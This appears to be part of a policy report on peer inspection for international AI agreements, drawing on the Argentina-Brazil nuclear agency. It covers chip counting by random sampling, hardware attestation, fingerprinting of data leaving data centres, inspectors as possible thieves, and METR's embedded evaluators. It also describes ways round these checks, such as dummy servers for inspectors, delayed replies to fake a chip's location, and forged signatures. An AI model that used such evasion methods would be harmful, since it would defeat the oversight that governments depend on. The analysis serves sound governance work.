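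ABACC may be hard to copy in another field. CEBRI, a Brazilian research institute, considered it as a precedent for cooperation on critical minerals. CEBRI attributes ABACC's survival to insulation from the foreign ministries, long-serving technical staff, symmetrical inspection and a shared interest in avoiding an arms race. The insulation seems overstated, since each foreign ministry has a seat on ABACC's Commission. CEBRI concludes that these conditions do not carry over neatly to minerals, where countries compete for profit. AI involves both a shared danger, as nuclear weapons do, and competition for profit, as minerals do.

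| Part of the nuclear system | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of all nuclear material | List of data centres, AI chips and sites holding dangerous models | Undeclared data centres |
| Common accounts | Shared register of chips by serial number | A copied model leaves no gap |
| Inspectors from the other country | Security specialists from a neighbour or rival | Inspectors may be thieves |
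| Panels and protected drawings | Checks on security controls, without access to weights | Inspectors see less |
| The IAEA's own conclusions | A global AI inspectorate | None exists |

### Declaring chips and data centres

Two governments could begin by giving each other a list of all their data centres with AI chips, the chips' serial numbers, and the sites that hold models above an agreed level of danger. They would not have to describe the models. Chips are a sensible place to start because they are physical objects and a thief needs them to run a stolen model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but that most other methods need years of research.

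The inspectors could also compare a country's list with its suppliers' sales records, much as ABACC matches one plant's shipments with the next plant's receipts. Chips are easier to check this way than most goods because so few companies make them. Only three companies produce the fast memory that advanced AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

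As with uranium, an inspector who starts from a declaration may never learn about a site left off it. Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice if its owner tried to hide it.

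Small neighbours would struggle to find secret AI sites themselves. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers the four countries where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear sites. In three of them, the investigation began mainly because of a tip from a national intelligence agency. A regional AI inspectorate would probably rely on the United States or China for similar tips, which would weaken its claim to be independent of them.

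### Counting chips by random sample

Suppose one country declares 20,000 AI chips and its neighbour declares 12,000. Inspectors from the smaller country pick serial numbers at random from the larger country's list, and staff at the data centre have to produce those chips at short notice. If 5 per cent of the 20,000 chips are missing, each check has a 95 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that every one of *n* checks does so is 0.95ⁿ. To bring this down to 5 per cent, the inspectors need:

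ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, or 59 checks

They would then have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. The formula slightly overestimates the work because it allows for drawing the same chip twice. Baker uses a version of it to estimate the cost of inspecting chips worldwide.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the inventory. Inspectors would therefore also need 59 checks to find a 5 per cent gap in the smaller country, but that gap would be 600 chips, compared with 1,000 in the larger country. To find 600 missing chips in the larger country, they would need 99 checks. The two governments would have to decide whether equal treatment meant the same number of inspections or the same chance of catching a given number of missing chips. North and South Korea never resolved a similar question about military bases.

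A thousand missing H100s, running together, could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in under twelve days. But sixteen are enough to run the stolen model described earlier, and by the same formula, inspectors would need about 3,700 checks to find that sixteen were missing. Random sampling therefore works well for catching a country that diverts chips for a large training run, but poorly for catching a small group running a stolen model.

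The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise a fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme included dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, put out for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If dummies went undetected half the time, inspectors would need 119 checks instead of 59.

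Hardware attestation makes this kind of fraud harder. An advanced chip contains a secret key that it can use to sign a message. Inspectors switch the chip on, send it a random number and check that it replies with a valid signature, which a sticker or a dead circuit board cannot produce.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. The disruption would be limited because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one American group of 1,056 chips, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, a country with 20,000 chips would already replace 90 a year, more than the 59 that inspectors would request for one round of checks.

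Between visits, inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies to a server they trust. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometres away. Neighbours are well placed to run these servers for each other. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, and anyone who copies the chip's key or takes over the server can fake the result. The method also does not work on chips still in crates, because they cannot reply.

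### Why a chip count cannot reveal a copied model

Inspectors who find all 59 chips in place still don't know whether someone has copied the model, because copying leaves the chips and the original file where they were. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent yet for detecting harm in advance.

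Inspectors would have to monitor what leaves a data centre instead of checking what is stored there. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for the network cables. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of each piece of data that passes. The owner keeps the data and the inspectors receive only the hashes. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the owner has to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Splitters in the optical fibre let each side see what the other receives, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

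By their calculation, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of revealing that the owner had misreported 0.1 per cent of the records. Inspectors would need roughly that precision, because if a data centre sent out a million gigabytes, 0.1 per cent would be 1,000 gigabytes, the size of the model in the earlier example.

But Cankaya and colleagues designed the device to catch an owner sending out the results of secret work. It would be less useful against a thief, because inspectors might discover the theft months later, and nobody can get a copy back. The design also depends on guards to stop anyone from walking out with a drive.

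Inspectors therefore need to test the defences before a theft as well as look for traces of one afterwards. They could choose a random day and ask for the record of every person and program that opened the file. They could check that copying it requires two people's approval, and that the limit on outgoing data works when someone tries to exceed it. As a tougher test, a team could try to steal a harmless file of the same size placed in the same storage. If the team succeeded, the company would have to fix the weakness. If it failed, that would be good evidence that the defences work, but only against the routes the team had tried.

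### Theft and diversion

ABACC checks whether the owners of nuclear material are diverting it, as NTI describes its task, and leaves each country to protect the material from thieves. A duty to guard model weights would mainly be a duty to prevent theft. The owner and the inspectors would usually want the same thing, because a company has good reason to want to know if someone is copying its most valuable product.

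That should make inspections less hostile than at an enrichment plant, but the owner's interests would still differ from the inspectors'. A company may spend too little on security, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. It may also prefer to keep quiet about a theft. A government might give a model to an ally and call it a theft, and inspectors could rarely prove otherwise. They could still establish whether the required controls had been working, so an agreement would be easier to enforce if states' compliance depended on those controls rather than on whether a theft had occurred.

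### When the inspector may be the thief

The most serious objection to peer inspection of AI is that the neighbour or rival sending the inspectors may be the one most likely to steal the model, and someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Brazil had a milder version of this worry about its centrifuges. Even if an Argentine engineer had memorised the shape of a bearing, Argentina would still have needed years to build the machine.

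The best approach is to keep inspectors away from the weights altogether. At Resende, panels hid the centrifuges, but inspectors learned what they needed from the pipes. In a data centre, they could similarly examine the doors, cables, locks and access records without opening the file that contains the weights. The owner could also forbid them to connect their own equipment. Under the rules American and Soviet officials worked out for inspecting each other's missiles, the hosts escorted the inspectors everywhere and supplied some of their equipment, which the inspectors could test against known standards.

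If a government will not let foreign inspectors into a facility, it can bring the chips to them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests moving a sample of chips to a neutral site after removing any parts that store data. This would work for counting chips and checking them for tampering, but inspectors would still have to see guards and cables on site.

Even an inspector who has no access to the weights learns how the site protects them, which would help a thief plan a break-in. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat the tension between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so rivals can accept a lot of exposure. However, knowing a missile base's location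 does not help anyone steal a missile unnoticed.

The risk of theft also depends on which country inspects. A state that already has an equally capable model gains less by stealing another, just as Argentina had less use for Brazil's centrifuges because it had its own way to enrich uranium. Similar capabilities on both sides would therefore matter more for AI inspections than they did for ABACC, where they mainly kept the exchange of visits fair.

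### Tests on site and the problem of encryption

If a country's duties depend on how dangerous a model is, inspectors need a way to test the model without taking a copy. Scher and Thiergart describe running the test inside a protected area of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The inspectors would get the scores without receiving the weights. The same technique could confirm that the company tested the same model its customers use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

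Harack and colleagues propose building a separate data centre, possibly in a neutral country, that both sides have fully inspected, and running sensitive tests there. They think nobody could yet verify compliance with detailed rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware methods and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least developed. For example, meters built into chips might take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

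Many of these methods rely on encryption or digital signatures, which look less safe than they did a year ago. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. If someone could forge a chip's signature, a fake chip could pass attestation and a real one could appear to be in the wrong country.

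One design Ansari discusses would build thousands of small signature checkers into each chip, using a method called ECDSA. These checkers would be fixed in the circuit and could not switch to a new method as software can, so if ECDSA turned out to be unsafe, the owner would have to replace the chips. Designers starting now have a better choice in the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not have the weaknesses that the two companies found.

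This is a good argument for counting chips by hand as well, since no mathematical discovery can falsify a physical count. Ansari recommends aiming for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, because tamper-proof hardware is probably out of reach. The IAEA's seals follow the same principle. Anyone with cutters can break one, but the next inspector will be able to tell.

### What six visitors at Anthropic showed

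The closest recent test of intrusive AI inspection took place inside a company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, were getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had company equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explained that Anthropic could require some redactions but could not veto METR's conclusions.

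The first results came out three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and identify which findings depended on the missing material.

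The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Inspectors can evidently see a great deal of secret material, keep most of it secret, and still disagree publicly with its owner.

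Readers have to trust METR about the evidence they cannot see, and not everyone does. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes and METR has too few people. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An inspector from a rival country would be less likely to be accused of friendship with the company's staff, and a treaty would make access harder to withdraw.

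But a foreign government's inspectors would have to work with much less access than METR had. Anthropic let METR's staff use its internal tools, but METR is a non-profit organisation that builds no competing model. METR's reports also did not cover the protection of weights, so they are evidence about access and redaction but little evidence about whether outsiders can judge security.

### Who would believe the results

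Other governments would have the same doubts about two neighbours inspecting each other's AI that they had about Argentina and Brazil before the IAEA became involved. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 inspection arrangements in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors in almost half of cases. ABACC combines the two approaches, because its inspectors come from the two countries but work for a joint agency.

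They argue that AI needs a new global inspectorate, partly because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. They also want unusual computing activity to trigger some inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse a friendly one. An automatic rule would have taken away Argentina's choice not to press Brazil over Cachimbo.

Staffing such a body would be hard. IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. ABACC avoids much of this cost by borrowing specialists from the nuclear industry for a few weeks a year. An AI agency could do the same, but its inspectors would then go back to companies that compete with the ones they had inspected.

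Two countries could start inspecting each other before a global body exists. ABACC's inspectors worked for almost two years before the IAEA's full inspections began. If the two countries used a system like Cankaya's and deposited the hashes with a third party, a later inspectorate could demand the matching data for past months. Nobody could do that with the early inspections in Argentina and Brazil. These checks would still cover only declared sites and the period for which the owner had kept the data.

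### Which countries could try it

The United States and China are the pair that matters most. Their AI industries are comparable, so each would have less to gain from stealing than a country far behind. But they are in dispute over Taiwan, suspect each other of espionage, and have little trade benefit to offer in return for inspection while their contest over chips continues. The Center for American Progress, an American research institute, advised readers not to expect a treaty from the two countries' AI talks in September 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that neither country has an institution with technical skill and authority over the most advanced models, so it is unclear who would send or receive the inspectors.

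A Brookings article argues against even treating these talks as arms control negotiations. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) is more hopeful, finding that the major powers are starting to agree about catastrophic dangers. Enemies have also inspected each other before. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Their job was easier than inspecting AI would be in one respect, because a missile is too large for a person to carry out unnoticed.

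Argentina and Brazil already inspect each other's nuclear facilities. The Loop's *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics* suggests that inspection between neighbours may suit other cases, and VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* proposes ABACC as a place to test AI tools for nuclear inspection. Neither is a plan for securing AI. The two countries have no leading AI developer, so they would have few dangerous models to protect, and ABACC's staff know about seals and uranium, not computer security. Argentina and Brazil could count each other's chips, but that would not address Washington's apparent objection to a customer in Brazil.

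Malaysia and Singapore may fit the known conditions best. They trade heavily with each other and are not in a military conflict. Both host large data centres full of imported chips, and the United States now requires licences for such chips because it fears diversion through either country. Avellar and Grunewald name them, with Thailand, as places to start asking for randomly chosen chips. The two governments could offer to check each other's inventories through a joint agency, and the United States could offer easier licences in return, much as suppliers rewarded Argentina and Brazil with better access to technology.

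Washington would want to check some of the results itself, since both governments profit from hosting data centres and might go easy on each other. Foreign companies also own many of the chips and nearly all the advanced models there. An American company might let Malaysian inspectors count its servers but refuse to show them how it protects a model. The agency would probably have to start with chips and earn access to security controls later. Starting small is no reason to dismiss the idea, since Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

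In the European Union, a common inspectorate like Euratom would be more natural, because the members already share an AI law and are used to inspectors from Brussels. Japan and South Korea would be another plausible pair. They dispute the ownership of some islets but are not preparing to fight over them, and South Korea's memory makers give it some influence over the supply of chips. As with nuclear inspection, though, they have little motive to inspect each other.

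### Equality with neighbours and with the leaders

Equal inspection between neighbours would answer part of the old complaint against the NPT. For example, Singaporeans could inspect a Malaysian data centre under rules that Malaysia had helped write, and Malaysians would have the same rights in Singapore. This could be enough to make security duties acceptable to governments that object more to American inspectors than to inspection itself.

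Mutual inspection would leave the larger inequalities in place. The two neighbours would still depend on American chips and foreign models, and someone else would decide which models were too dangerous to publish. ABACC has the same limit, since it places no duties on the five nuclear powers.

Duties to protect AI model weights would fall first on the United States and China. By admitting foreign inspectors, those two countries could accept a burden that the NPT never placed on the nuclear powers. Brazil or India could reasonably ask for places on the inspection teams in return for accepting the rules at home. The companies being inspected would probably object, because most of the countries that complain about inequality have no comparable model and so have the most to gain from stealing one.
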